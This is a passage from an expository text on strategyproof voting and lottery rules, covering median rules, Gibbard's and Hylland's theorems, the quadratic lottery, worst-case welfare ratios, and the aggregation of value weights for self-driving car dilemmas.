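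Lotteries matter because these two voters rank the options identically but would choose differently between C for certain and a coin toss between A and B. A strategyproof lottery rule may therefore be able to make some use of their cardinal utilities.

Another way to avoid the problem is to limit the preferences that people might have. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* states the ranking theorem for rules with three or more alternatives and no restriction on voters' preferences. A restriction is reasonable in some decisions, particularly when the options lie along a line.

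### The average and the median

Suppose five stakeholders have to agree on what percentage of a health budget to spend on prevention. Their ideal figures are 10, 20, 30, 80 and 90. If they report these honestly, the average is 46.

Anyone who dislikes that result can move it by exaggerating. The stakeholder who wants 30 can report 0, which lowers the average from 46 to 40. The one who wants 90 can report 100, which raises it from 46 to 48. If all five exaggerate as much as they can, the reports are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, and the average is 40. Nobody can then move the average closer to what they want, because the three who want a lower figure can't go below 0 and the two who want a higher one can't go above 100.

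Suppose the result is now the median, or middle report, which is 30 if everyone is honest. The stakeholder who wants 80 gains nothing by reporting 100, because her report is above the median either way. She can change the result only by reporting less than 30, which would lower it and make it worse for her. Similarly, people who want less than 30 could only raise the result by misreporting, and the person who wants 30 already has it. Honest reporting is therefore everyone's best strategy if their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite figure and likes other figures less the further they lie from it on either side.

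If the condition fails, a stakeholder can gain by misreporting her preference. For example, someone who thinks prevention works only with full funding might like 100 best, 0 second best, and anything in between less the further it is from 0. If she replaces the stakeholder at 90 and honestly reports 100, the median is 30, but if she reports 0, it falls to 20, which she prefers.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which people with single-peaked preferences report only their favourite point. He proved that every such rule that is strategyproof, efficient and treats voters alike takes the median of the reports, possibly with some fixed extra ballots, which later writers call phantom voters. For example, adding phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80 to the five stakeholders' reports gives 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 80 and 90, whose median is 40. The average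 was also 40 when everyone exaggerated, but with phantoms the stakeholders reach that result by reporting truthfully.

*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects evenly spaced phantoms with a form of proportionality. If three stakeholders want 0 and two want 100, the phantoms produce 40, whereas the plain median is 0. A group that worries about minorities therefore has a reason to use phantoms, although none of the five then gets their ideal outcome, as three would under the plain median.

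A median ignores how strongly people feel. If the two stakeholders at 80 and 90 had wanted 31 and 32 instead, the plain median would still be 30. It would also be 30 if anything below 80 were a disaster for them and the other three barely cared. In the original example, the options fit on a line with C between A and B, and all 100 stakeholders have single-peaked preferences along it. Ordered by favourite option, the stakeholders are A's 45 supporters, then C's 15, then B's 40. The two people in the middle both favour C, so C wins, and nobody has any reason to lie. But C also wins if the two large groups value it at only 0.1, even though A then has nearly twice as much welfare. For these voters, the median selects the same option as strategic range voting, but nobody has to guess what the others will do.

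### Averaging the values of a majority and a minority

Stakeholders often disagree about how to weigh several considerations, and a single number can't capture that. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a method for the dilemmas in the Moral Machine. They describe each outcome of an accident by a list of features, such as who would die, and represent each person by a list of weights on those features. An outcome's score for a person is the sum of its features multiplied by that person's weights. A self-driving car would average everyone's weights and choose the outcome with the higher score under those averages.

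Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this method with a simple model. A minority makes up a share α of the population, below one half, and everyone within each group has the same weights. Each list of weights is an arrow of length 1, so a group can't exaggerate by reporting larger numbers, but it can report an arrow that points in a different direction. Each group wants the car to agree with it as often as possible. If the pairs of outcomes that the car faces are spread evenly over all directions, two arrows disagree on a share of choices equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so groups at right angles disagree on half of all choices.

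Even when both groups are honest, the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputed choices, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. The table shows the model's results for a 30% minority.

| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputed choices the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
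| 170° | 94% | 4% |

Where the two arrows point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and the remainder points in the larger group's direction. The minority therefore loses most of its influence when the two groups disagree most. By contrast, when a single figure is averaged, a minority of 30% moves the result 30% of the way towards its ideal, however far apart the groups are.

Strategic reporting makes the minority worse off. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly in the majority's true direction, because the majority's arrow has more weight. The minority can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most the angle whose sine is α/(1 − α), or about 25 degrees when the minority's share, α, is 30%. To turn it that far, the minority reports an arrow at right angles to the result it expects. The majority anticipates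 this and reports an arrow 25 degrees to the other side of its true direction, so the two distortions cancel. In this equilibrium, the majority wins every disputed choice.

The groups can each settle on one report in equilibrium only if the angle between their true directions is less than 180 degrees minus the largest angle by which the minority can turn the average. This limit is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30% and about 125 degrees for one of 45%. Beyond it, the minority can gain by pulling the average towards its own direction from either side. If the majority guards against a pull from the left, the minority switches to the right, and then the majority has to switch too. Groups that are close in size and almost diametrically opposed, whose disputes most need a settlement, therefore never reach a stable pair of reports.

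Feffer and colleagues assume identical group members only to isolate the effect of averaging. They argue informally that members needn't conspire if they know the size of each group and the direction of the average, though that is still a lot to know. Such precise exaggeration would also be harder under Noothigattu's method, which infers weights from answers to dilemmas, than in their model, where people report their weights directly. The shortfall under honest reports does not depend on any of this, so it is the more serious finding for anyone who wants to average people's values in a machine.

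Medians don't solve the problem. With several weights, one can take the median of each separately. Feffer and colleagues note that no individual can then gain by lying, though a coordinated group sometimes can. In their model, this rule gives the majority every disputed choice even when both groups are honest, so the minority does worse than under averaging. The geometric median, which is the list of weights with the smallest total distance to everyone's lists, is not strategyproof in general. Feffer and colleagues also doubt that a better formula would be enough. The choice of features already shapes what participants can express, and some earlier studies suggest that voting leads to better results when people also discuss the question.

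Of the rules discussed, only random dictatorship is both strategyproof and proportional. It applies the weights of a randomly drawn participant, so a minority of 30% has a 30% chance of deciding. But the minority wins about 30% of the disputes only if the manufacturer draws a new participant for each choice, rather than once for the whole fleet. The usual objections are that the rule leaves too much to chance, ignores everyone except the person drawn, and may not suit momentous decisions.

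## Which lottery rules leave no reason to misreport?

Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and she then gets the option she named as her favourite. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which other rules have this property when each ballot holds a strict ranking. One of his examples draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. A voter who reverses those two on her ballot can only push the result towards the one she likes less, so lying doesn't help her. Lying also doesn't help if a coin toss decides which of these two rules applies.

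### Gibbard's theorem

He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is built in the same way. It is a probability mixture of simpler rules, and each simpler rule either reads only one fixed voter's ballot (Gibbard called these unilateral) or can only choose between two fixed options (he called these duple). Each simpler rule must also meet two conditions:

- Moving an option up a ballot never lowers its probability.
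- If a voter reorders her top few options among themselves, or reorders the options below them, the total probability of those top few stays the same.

Conversely, any mixture of such rules is strategyproof.

In the proof, one voter swaps two neighbouring options, X and Y, on her ballot. Suppose both are among her top three or both are below them. If the swap raised the total probability of her top three, a voter who values each of those at nearly 1 and everything else at nearly 0 would gain by swapping. If the swap lowered the total, a voter with similar values whose true ranking was the swapped one would gain by reversing it. So the total can't change. The same is true for any other number of top options that doesn't separate X from Y, so the swap can only move probability between X and Y.

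Gibbard then shows that the amount it moves is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on this voter's ballot and one that depends only on which voters rank X above Y. The first terms add up to rules that each depend on a single ballot, and the second terms add up to contests between two options.

Most groups would also want a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike. According to Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, Salvador Barberà showed that this leaves only two methods and mixtures of them. The first method draws a voter at random and chooses her first, second or third option with fixed probabilities that never rise down the ballot. The second draws two options at random and gives each a chance that depends on how many voters prefer it to the other and never falls as that number grows.

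### What efficiency rules out

Many of these rules can choose an option even when everyone prefers another. For example, a rule that sometimes holds a vote between only A and B will sometimes choose one of them even when all 100 stakeholders rank C first. An ex post efficient rule never does this, so it can't include votes between two fixed options.

That leaves rules that depend on only one ballot. Suppose the voter who casts it ranks X above Y. If everyone else did too, efficiency would require Y to have no chance. Since the other ballots don't affect the outcome, Y has no chance however the others vote. The same argument rules out every option except that voter's favourite. With three or more options, the only strategyproof and ex post efficient rules are therefore random dictatorships, in which each voter has a fixed chance of deciding the outcome. Gibbard credits this result to Hugo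 Sonnenschein. If the rule also treats voters alike, their chances are equal.

In the example, random dictatorship chooses A with probability 0.45, B with 0.40 and C with 0.15. The expected utilities are:

- A's supporters: 0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.54
- B's supporters: 0.40 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.49
- the 15 who prefer C: 0.15 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.27

All 100 stakeholders would again be better off if C were chosen for certain, which would give the groups utilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 1. The rankings alone don't show this, because A's supporters prefer a certain C to the lottery only if they value C above about 0.53, and B's supporters only if they value it above about 0.47. The stakeholders could all agree to name C, but each member of the two large groups would then gain by breaking the agreement.

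Gibbard used a compromise of this kind to prove a more restrictive result: a strategyproof rule that is also ex ante efficient under all utilities that fit the rankings must be a plain dictatorship. Any random dictatorship in which two or more people could decide fails this efficiency test, because one can always invent an option that is nobody's favourite but that everyone prefers to the draw. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) gives an extreme case with 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Every voter has a different favourite, and they all rank the remaining option second. Random dictatorship never chooses that option and instead picks one that only a single voter ranks first.

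Gibbard considered all the rules in his theorem "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide. Brandl and colleagues read the theorem more favourably, because a uniform draw treats voters fairly and is commonly used to assign objects such as houses. They also point out that random dictatorship leaves the result to chance whenever two voters have different favourites, which happens in almost every election. An option that 99 of 100 people rank last still has a 1% chance of winning if the remaining person ranks it first.

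Under some further conditions, random dictatorships are still the only rules that qualify when strategyproofness is replaced by a weaker requirement. McLennan (2007) required only that a voter can't expect to gain by misreporting if she thinks of the other voters' preferences as independent draws from a single distribution. A weaker requirement is reasonable in a large election because nobody knows what the others will report.

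### Ballots that contain utilities

All these rules read only rankings, and one might expect ballots with utilities to make room for better ones.

Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, allowed any ballot that can be filled in only a finite number of ways. He required every voter, whatever her utilities, to have one ballot that is best however the others vote. Such a rule must again be a mixture of rules that one person controls and rules confined to two options. A ballot with whole-number scores from 0 to 100 is finite, so the theorem covers most ballots that a group could print. But Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen stress that the proof depends on finiteness, so it doesn't apply when voters report their exact utilities.

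Aanund Hylland dealt with exact utilities in 1980, in a paper that remained unpublished. Dutta and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version of his theorem under these conditions:

- There are at least three options.
- Each voter reports utilities on a 0–1 scale and has a single favourite, and any such utilities are possible.
- The rule is strategyproof.
- The rule is unanimous, which means that if everyone has the same favourite, it wins for certain.

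The only rules that meet all four conditions are random dictatorships, even though unanimity is a weaker requirement than ex post efficiency. Even if voters report precise utilities, the rule must still ignore everything except their favourites.

The reason lies in near-ties, where a voter values two options almost equally. Suppose a rule treats two voters alike, and the first likes A best while the second values B at 1, A at 0.999 and C at much less. If the second voter named A as her favourite too, A would win for certain, which is worth 0.999 to her. Her honest ballot must be worth at least as much, so it must lead to A or B almost every time. Dutta and colleagues show that the probability is split between the two favourites in the same way in every such near-tie, which means equally for voters treated alike.

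The rule can't give C any chance as a compromise, even when both voters value it at nearly 1. Suppose A's supporter is replaced by somebody who likes C best, A almost as much and B not at all. Her favourite is nearly tied with B on the other ballot, so an honest ballot gives her equal chances of C and B. If she copied the ballot of A's supporter instead, she would get something she likes unless B came up. To leave her no reason to do this, B must come up at least half the time when A's supporter and B's supporter face each other. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, A must also come up at least half the time, which leaves no chance for C. C can't have a chance when the two voters value it less either, because under a strategyproof rule an option's probability never falls when a voter raises its score. Dutta and colleagues extend the result to more voters by treating two of them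 as one person and repeating the argument.

(One step of their proof swapped two limits without justification, as John Hegeman noticed. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) supplied another argument in an erratum with the same title.)

Ruling out near-ties between a voter's first and second choices leaves slightly more room for strategyproof rules that use utilities. Dutta and colleagues give an example with two voters and three options in which nobody values their second choice above 0.9. When the voters have different favourites and both score the remaining option at 0.5 or more, the rule gives that option a chance of up to 1/11 and splits the rest equally between the favourites. Otherwise it tosses a coin between the two favourites. This rule is unanimous and strategyproof, and it uses utilities. If the remaining option's chance were higher than 1/11, a voter who liked that option best and valued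 another at 0.9 could gain by pretending to prefer the other. If second choices can be worth up to 0.99, the limit falls to 1/101. Dutta and colleagues also prove that, as the smallest allowed gap between first and second choices shrinks to zero, any convergent sequence of unanimous, strategyproof rules approaches a random dictatorship.

### Voters with several favourites

Gibbard noted that his theorem fails when voters may be indifferent between options, and he gave a serial dictatorship as a counterexample. A fixed dictator narrows the list to the options she likes best, and if there are several, a second person, whom he called the "prime henchman", chooses among them. This rule is strategyproof, but it isn't a mixture of rules that each depend on one ballot or choose between only two options. Gibbard didn't think the counterexample helped much, because his theorem still applies whenever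 nobody is indifferent.

For ballots that report utilities, *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences* extends the result to voters with ties. A strategyproof and unanimous rule is then a weak random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed share of the probability and the rule can divide that share in any way among her favourites. In the example, a tiny change in utilities can therefore greatly change C's probability. If everyone in the two large groups valued C at 1, level with their own favourite, the rule could choose C for certain, but if they valued it at 0.999, C would get only the 0.15 from its own supporters.

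Some weak random dictatorships also give voters a reason to lie. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to ballots with ties is both strategyproof and efficient, even under a much weaker form of strategyproofness. A rule is efficient here if no other lottery is better for everyone than the one it picks under stochastic dominance, which compares lotteries by rankings alone. Random dictatorship meets this standard when nobody is indifferent.

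### A lottery that makes honest scores worthwhile

Hylland's theorem leaves one obvious way out, which is to give up unanimity. Honest rules that use utilities are then easy to build.

Suppose a rule draws one voter at random and uses the utilities on her ballot to pick the best lottery for her from a fixed menu. She can't do better than report those utilities honestly. If the menu includes every option with certainty, she gets her favourite, and the rule is random dictatorship. To reveal anything about her second choice, the rule must leave the certain outcomes off the menu, so that she has to trade one probability against another.

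Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz designed such a menu for three options. They wanted to get people to reveal information, not to choose well for a group, but Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen call the rule the quadratic lottery and use it to improve worst-case welfare. If the drawn voter reports a value of a for her middle option, the probabilities are:

- best option: (4 − a²)/6
- middle option: (1 + 2a)/6
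- worst option: (1 − a)²/6

They add up to 1 for every a. Let u be her true value for the middle option. Her expected utility once drawn is then

(4 − a²)/6 + u × (1 + 2a)/6

The derivative of her expected utility with respect to a is (u − a)/3. It is positive when she reports less than her true value and negative when she reports more, so her expected utility is highest at a = u. Misreporting lowers it by exactly (a − u)²/6. She can't gain by changing the order of the options either, because the rule never gives a lower-ranked option a better chance than a higher-ranked one.

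This is another form of the von Neumann–Morgenstern question about gambles. When a voter raises her report slightly above a, her middle option gains some probability, with a share a of it coming from her best option and a share 1 − a from her worst. She is swapping a gamble with a chance a of her best option, and otherwise her worst, for her middle option. She should keep raising her report until a reaches the value at which she is indifferent between the two.

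In the example, a supporter of A values C at 0.6. If she scores honestly and the draw picks her, she gets A with probability 0.607, C with 0.367 and B with 0.027. Scoring C at 0, which helped A's supporters under range voting, now lowers her expected utility by 0.06 if she is drawn. All 45 supporters can't gain by doing this together either, because each ballot contributes to the result separately. Honest scoring is therefore best here, but each voter has only a 1% chance of being drawn, so the lie lowers her expected utility by only 0.0006 overall, and the rule does little to discourage careless scoring.

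Over all 100 ballots, the quadratic lottery chooses A with probability 0.296, B with 0.295 and C with 0.409. The three groups' expected utilities are 0.542, 0.540 and 0.498. Each group does at least slightly better than under random dictatorship, but all three would prefer to have C for certain.

However, the rule can choose options that nobody wants. If everyone ranks A first and B last and values C at 0.6, A wins only 61% of the time and B wins about 2.7% of the time. If everyone instead considers C worthless, B wins one time in six. Even a unanimous favourite never has more than a two-thirds chance of winning.

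The table compares the rule with three ordinal rules that are also strategyproof, first with the original utilities and then with both large groups valuing C at 0.1. C gives the highest welfare in the first case, 66, and A gives the highest in the second, 45.

| Rule | Chance of C (valued at 0.6) | Expected welfare | Chance of C (valued at 0.1) | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 15% | 48.0 | 15% | 41.6 |
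| Coin toss between a drawn voter's top two | 50% | 55.4 | 50% | 34.1 |
| Majority vote between two drawn options | 67% | 58.8 | 67% | 30.5 |
| Quadratic lottery | 41% | 53.5 | 27% | 39.1 |

The three ordinal rules can't distinguish the two cases. Random dictatorship does badly when C is a good compromise and well when it isn't, while the others do the reverse. The quadratic lottery has the highest average over the two cases, 46.3 against about 44.7 for each of the other rules, though it isn't the best in either. The gain is modest given how much more information the ballots contain, and a group that thought C was probably a good compromise would do better with one of the ordinal rules that do well in that case.

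### Honesty only for some voters

A group might accept a rule that gives no reason to misreport to the kinds of voters it expects to have. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) studies rules in which voters submit only rankings, and he requires honest ranking to be the best strategy only for voters whose utilities belong to a chosen set. He then asks how far such a rule can reduce the role of chance.

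His first rule chooses an option for certain if all but at most k voters rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. With three options, nobody gains by lying if everyone values their middle option at no more than 1/(k + 1). For example, take k = 1 and suppose that 98 of 100 voters rank C first, one ranks A first and one ranks B first. If A's supporter, whose middle option is C, switches her vote to C, then C wins for certain. This replaces a 1% chance of A and a 1% chance of B with an extra 2% chance of C, so she gains if she values C above 0.5. A larger k lets the rule choose an option for certain in more cases, but fewer voters meet the limit, which falls to 1/41 when k = 40.

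His second rule elects any option that a majority ranks first, and otherwise gives an equal chance to every option that at least one voter ranks first. With three options, it is safe if nobody values their middle option above 0.5. In the example, members of the two large groups exceed this limit because they value C at 0.6. The rule also gives A, B and C a chance of one third each, regardless of how many supporters each has. Both rules work for voters who care about little besides their favourite, so they are least useful when a compromise would be valuable.

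Lederer also considers rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one. In the example, C is the Condorcet winner because it beats A by 55 to 45 and B by 60 to 40. With three options, a rule can elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise give all three an equal chance, but this is safe only for voters who value their middle option at exactly 0.5. An equal chance of all three is worth (1 + u)/3 to a voter who values her middle option at u. This is more than u if u is below 0.5, so she may want to create a cycle to stop her middle option from winning. If u is above 0.5, it is less than u, and she may want to break a cycle so that her middle option wins. With four or more options, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is safe for any set of utilities that meets some mild symmetry conditions, even if the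 set contains only one utility function for each ranking.

His last result is that if voters might value their top two options almost equally, no ex post efficient rule in this framework can be much more decisive than random dictatorship. For example, if second choices among three options can be worth 0.99, no such rule can guarantee an option that 60% of voters rank first more than about a 62% chance of winning.

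### Drawing a shortlist

*Strategy-proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) relaxes a different assumption. Its rules use chance to select a shortlist, and a later procedure picks one option from it. Voters rank the possible shortlists by conditional expected utility, which is the average utility of a shortlist's options, weighted by how likely the voter thinks each is to be the final choice.

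Such ballots contain some information about how strongly voters prefer one option to another. If all options on a shortlist have the same chance, a shortlist of A and B is a coin toss, so a supporter of A ranks a shortlist of C alone above it only if she values C above 0.5.

Karmokar and colleagues assume at least three options and look for rules that are strategyproof and unanimous. If voters can have their own, unequal estimates of the shortlisted options' chances, only random dictatorships qualify. These draw one voter at random and shortlist only that voter's favourite. If everyone expects equal chances, the rule can also draw two voters and shortlist both their favourites, which is called a random bi-dictatorship. A larger family of rules, in which an option's chances depend on which group of voters ranks it first, exists only with exactly three options and at least four voters.

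But all the rules they find depend only on the voters' favourites, so the information about intensity goes unused. In the example, suppose we draw two stakeholders uniformly at random and toss a fair coin between their favourites. C wins with probability 0.15, the same as under random dictatorship.

### The open case

Nobody seems to have a complete list of the strategyproof rules that use exact utilities and need not be unanimous. The list would include the quadratic lottery and any other rule that draws a voter and offers her a fixed menu. Dutta and colleagues mention a 1998 result by Barberà, Anna Bogomolnaia and Harrie van der Stel that strategyproof rules that respond smoothly enough to utilities use ballots only one at a time. Rules that respond in jumps are harder to classify. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen called the general problem open and noted that counterexamples had already disproved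 some plausible guesses modelled on Gibbard's theorem. Lederer cites examples of work on rules that use utilities, from Hylland to a 2020 paper by Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, but mentions no general solution. A strategyproof rule that is better at choosing compromises may therefore exist, but by Hylland's theorem it would sometimes have to reject an option that every voter ranks first.

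## How much welfare do those rules give up?

In the original example, random dictatorship has an expected welfare of 47.95, or 73% of the 66 that C offers, and the quadratic lottery has about 53.5, or 81%. These percentages depend on the stakeholders' utilities, and a group usually has to choose its rule before it knows them. Computer scientists therefore measure a rule by its worst case:

welfare ratio = the lowest possible value of (expected welfare under the rule) / (welfare of the best option)

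A rule's ratio is the smallest share of the best possible welfare that it secures, across all utilities voters might have on the 0–1 scale. A rule with a ratio of 0.5 always secures at least half of the best welfare. With two options, a majority vote has a ratio of 1, so the problem arises only with three or more options.

### Many options

Choosing one of the m options uniformly at random gives an expected welfare of at least 1/m of the best option's welfare. Each of the n voters gives some option a full point, so the average welfare of the options is at least n/m, and no option can have more than n.

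Random dictatorship is hardly better in the worst case. In Dutta and colleagues' example with 1,000 different favourites, the option that everyone ranks second has a welfare of nearly 1,000 if all voters value it at nearly 1, while the winner's is only about 1. A majority vote between two randomly drawn options can do even worse. Suppose two equally large camps rank each other's favourite last, a few other voters rank both favourites at the bottom, and every other option is nearly worthless to both camps. Each camp's favourite then loses to every option except perhaps the other camp's favourite, so the rule picks one of the two only if it draws exactly that pair. With ten options, this happens one time in 45. In general, this rule's ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/m² as the number of options, m, grows.

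Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a strategyproof rule with a better guarantee, a ratio of at least 0.37 × m^(−3/4). With probability 3/4, it picks an option uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws a voter and picks at random from her top √m options. The first method is enough when the best option has fairly low welfare or when voters like many options. In other cases, enough voters rank the best option in their top √m for the second method to pick it reasonably often. But the guarantee exceeds 1/m only when there are more than 53 options, and with 10,000 options it is only 0.037%.

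Lee (2013), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, raised the guarantee to order m^(−2/3). Lee's rule picks a voter at random and tosses a coin. On heads it chooses her favourite option, and on tails it chooses at random from her top m^(1/3) options (the top ten of 1,000, for example).

To see why this works, suppose a of the n voters value the best option at nearly 1 and have it among their top m^(1/3). The others, who are the great majority, care only about their own favourites, which are spread evenly over the remaining options. The best option then has a welfare of a, and each of the others has about n/m. Two cases contribute most of the ratio:

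- The coin lands tails, the rule draws one of the a supporters and it picks the best option. This adds a/(2n × m^(1/3)).
- The coin lands heads and the rule draws one of the others. Her favourite has n/(ma) times the welfare of the best option, so this adds n/(2ma).

The first term rises with a and the second falls, but their product is always 1/(4 × m^(4/3)), so the two positive terms add up to at least m^(−2/3). With 1,000 options, the guarantee is about 1% in the worst case, when a tenth of the voters support the best option. Lee also has to account for voters who like the best option but rank it just below the cut-off. They must also like everything above the cut-off, so a draw from their top options usually picks something they value.

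### The worst-case profile

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also proved that no strategyproof ordinal rule can have a ratio better than order m^(−2/3). Their proof uses a single set of utilities on which every such rule performs badly.

In one example, 1,100 voters choose among 1,001 options, one of which is X. A thousand of the voters each have a different favourite, value everything else at almost nothing and rank X last. The other 100 voters each like a separate group of ten options, with no overlap between groups and X in none of them. Each of these voters values her ten options at nearly 1, X at very slightly less and the rest at almost nothing.

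X has a welfare of about 100. Each other option has about 2, one point from the voter whose favourite it is and one from the voter who has it in her group. A rule therefore has to choose X often to do well, but strategyproofness prevents this. Gibbard's theorem lets us check only mixtures of one-ballot rules and contests between two options. We can also assume that the mixture treats all voters and all options alike, because shuffling their names at random before applying a rule never lowers its ratio.

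- A rule that draws two options and compares them includes X with probability 2/1,001.
- A rule that uses one ballot can't give X a better chance than any option ranked above it, or the voter would gain by swapping the two. X therefore has at most a 1/1,001 chance on the ballots that rank it last, and at most 1/11 on the ballots that rank it eleventh. Over all 1,100 ballots, this averages about 0.9%.

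Expected welfare is then at most about 2.9, or 3% of X's welfare. X is never in the top ten here, so Lee's rule never chooses it and achieves only about 2% of X's welfare.

The exponent comes from a trade-off in building the profile. If X has g supporters who each rank k options above it, the rule achieves roughly 2/g + g/(mk) of the best welfare. Adding supporters lowers the first term by making the other options worse relative to X, but it also raises the second. The sets of options that different supporters rank above X can't overlap without raising the welfare of those options, so k can be at most about m/g, and X must rank higher on each supporter's ballot as g grows. The two terms are of the same order when g is about m^(2/3).

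The swapping argument also applies to rules that use the utilities on only one ballot, such as the quadratic lottery, but not to rules that combine utilities from several ballots. Lee's claim that "it is impossible to find a better voting scheme" goes further than the proof, because the matching bound covers only ordinal rules and one-ballot rules.

### Rules that combine several people's utilities

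For strategyproof rules of any kind, the only general limit that Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen could prove is that the ratio stays below 0.94. Their proof needs three voters and three options:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Welfare** | **2.3** | **2** | **1** |

A rule with a ratio of 0.94 needs expected welfare of at least 2.162, so it must choose X with probability at least 0.54. Voter 1's expected utility is then at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.838.

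Suppose she reports that X is nearly worthless to her. On the reported utilities, Y has the highest welfare at 2, followed by X at 1.6 and Z at 1. If p(X) and p(Y) are the new probabilities of X and Y, reported welfare is 1 + 0.6 × p(X) + p(Y). This must be at least 1.88, so 0.6 × p(X) + p(Y) is at least 0.88. Her true expected utility is 0.7 × p(X) + p(Y), which is therefore also at least 0.88, so she gains by lying.

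This leaves a wide gap. With 1,001 options, an ordinal rule can't guarantee more than 3% of the best welfare, while nobody has proved that a cardinal rule can't guarantee 90%. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove a stricter limit for voters who may be indifferent between options, of order log log m / log m, where m is the number of options. They treat each way of handing out items as an option, so people are indifferent between all the ways that give them the same item. This limit slowly shrinks towards zero as m grows, but it requires at least 10^24 options for 100 voters.

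Nobody seems to have closed the gap since. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a result by Bhaskar and colleagues that the best strategyproof lottery rules for electing committees and dividing budgets are essentially ordinal. This is some evidence against a large gain from using cardinal utilities, though it concerns a different scaling.

### Three options

Most stakeholder votes have few options, and the rules give up less welfare in such votes. The table gives welfare ratios for three options and a large number of voters.

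| Strategyproof rule | Welfare ratio |
|---|---|
| Random option | 0.333 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.5 |
| Majority vote between two drawn options | 0.5 |
| Best ordinal rule that uses one ballot | 0.610–0.611 |
| Best ordinal rule | 0.616–0.641 |
| Quadratic lottery | 0.618 |
| 29% random dictatorship, 71% quadratic lottery | above 0.660 |
| Best rule of any kind | below 0.94 |

The rule that guarantees 0.610 draws a voter at random, then chooses her favourite about 49% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin between her top two. Adding a 5.7% chance of a majority vote between two randomly drawn options raises the guarantee to 0.616. Mixing the quadratic lottery with random dictatorship guarantees more than 0.660, above the limit of 0.641 for ordinal rules. So using the numbers on the ballots improves the guarantee, even for a rule that uses only one ballot.

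However, a one-ballot rule can't guarantee more than 0.75 of the maximum welfare. Suppose two voters have different favourites and both value a third option, their second choice, at nearly 1. That option has a welfare of nearly 2, but such a rule can choose it with probability at most one half, and the other two options each have a welfare of only 1.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found these values by treating the problem as a game between a designer, who picks a rule, and an adversary, who picks the utilities. For an ordinal rule, the adversary needs to consider only utilities close to 0 or 1. Changing a middle option's value without changing the ranking doesn't change the lottery, so the share of the best welfare moves in only one direction as the value rises, and the adversary can push the value to one end of its range. The upper limits for ordinal rules come from five sets of utilities,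 each with 23,000 voters.

In the original example, the mixture with a ratio above 0.660 does better than its worst case, with an expected welfare of 51.9, or 79% of the best. If the two large groups value C at only 0.1, its expected welfare is 39.8 out of 45, or 88%. A worst-case guarantee can also mean less welfare in an ordinary case, since the quadratic lottery alone does better than the mixture when C is a good compromise.

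### Honesty and rankings as separate costs

An ordinal rule can lose welfare even if everyone is honest. Suppose three voters rank the options X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. A rule that treats voters and options alike has to give each option a chance of one third. But if the third voter values X at nearly 1, and the first two consider their second choices nearly worthless, X has a welfare of about 2 and the others have about 1. Expected welfare is then about 4/3, two thirds of the best. This argument does not assume strategyproofness. A majority vote between two options drawn at random is strategyproof and guarantees two thirds with three voters and three options, so in this small case requiring strategyproofness does not lower the welfare an ordinal rule can guarantee.

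Distortion measures the welfare lost by using only rankings. It is usually defined as the best possible welfare divided by the rule's expected welfare, so a distortion of 10 is a welfare ratio of 1/10. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) showed that the lowest distortion a lottery rule can achieve when voters rank honestly is of order √m for m options. This holds both when each voter's best option is worth 1 and when each voter's utilities add up to 1.

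Their rule starts from committees of √m options. It needs a lottery over committees that is stable, which means that for every option X, the average number of voters who prefer X to the whole committee is below n/√m. Such a lottery always exists. Half the time, the rule draws a committee and picks one of its members at random, and half the time it picks any option at random. The proof that this works is short:

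1. Everyone who doesn't prefer X to the whole committee likes some member at least as much as X. The members' combined welfare is therefore at least the welfare of X minus one point for each voter who does prefer X, and on average at least W(X) − n/√m.
2. Picking one of the √m members divides this by √m, which leaves W(X)/√m − n/m.
3. A random option has an expected welfare of at least n/m, which cancels the subtracted term.
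4. Each half has a chance of 1/2, so expected welfare is at least W(X)/(2√m), whichever option X is.

No rule that uses only rankings can do much better. For example, 100 voters might each have a different favourite but fall into ten groups of ten, each with a shared second choice. The rule must give at least one of these ten second choices a probability of at most 10%. If only the group that shares this option values its second choice highly, the option has a welfare of 10 and every other option has about 1, so the rule's expected welfare is at most about 1.9.

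With 0–1 scaling and lottery rules, the two costs compare as follows.

| | Voters are honest anyway | Rule must be strategyproof |
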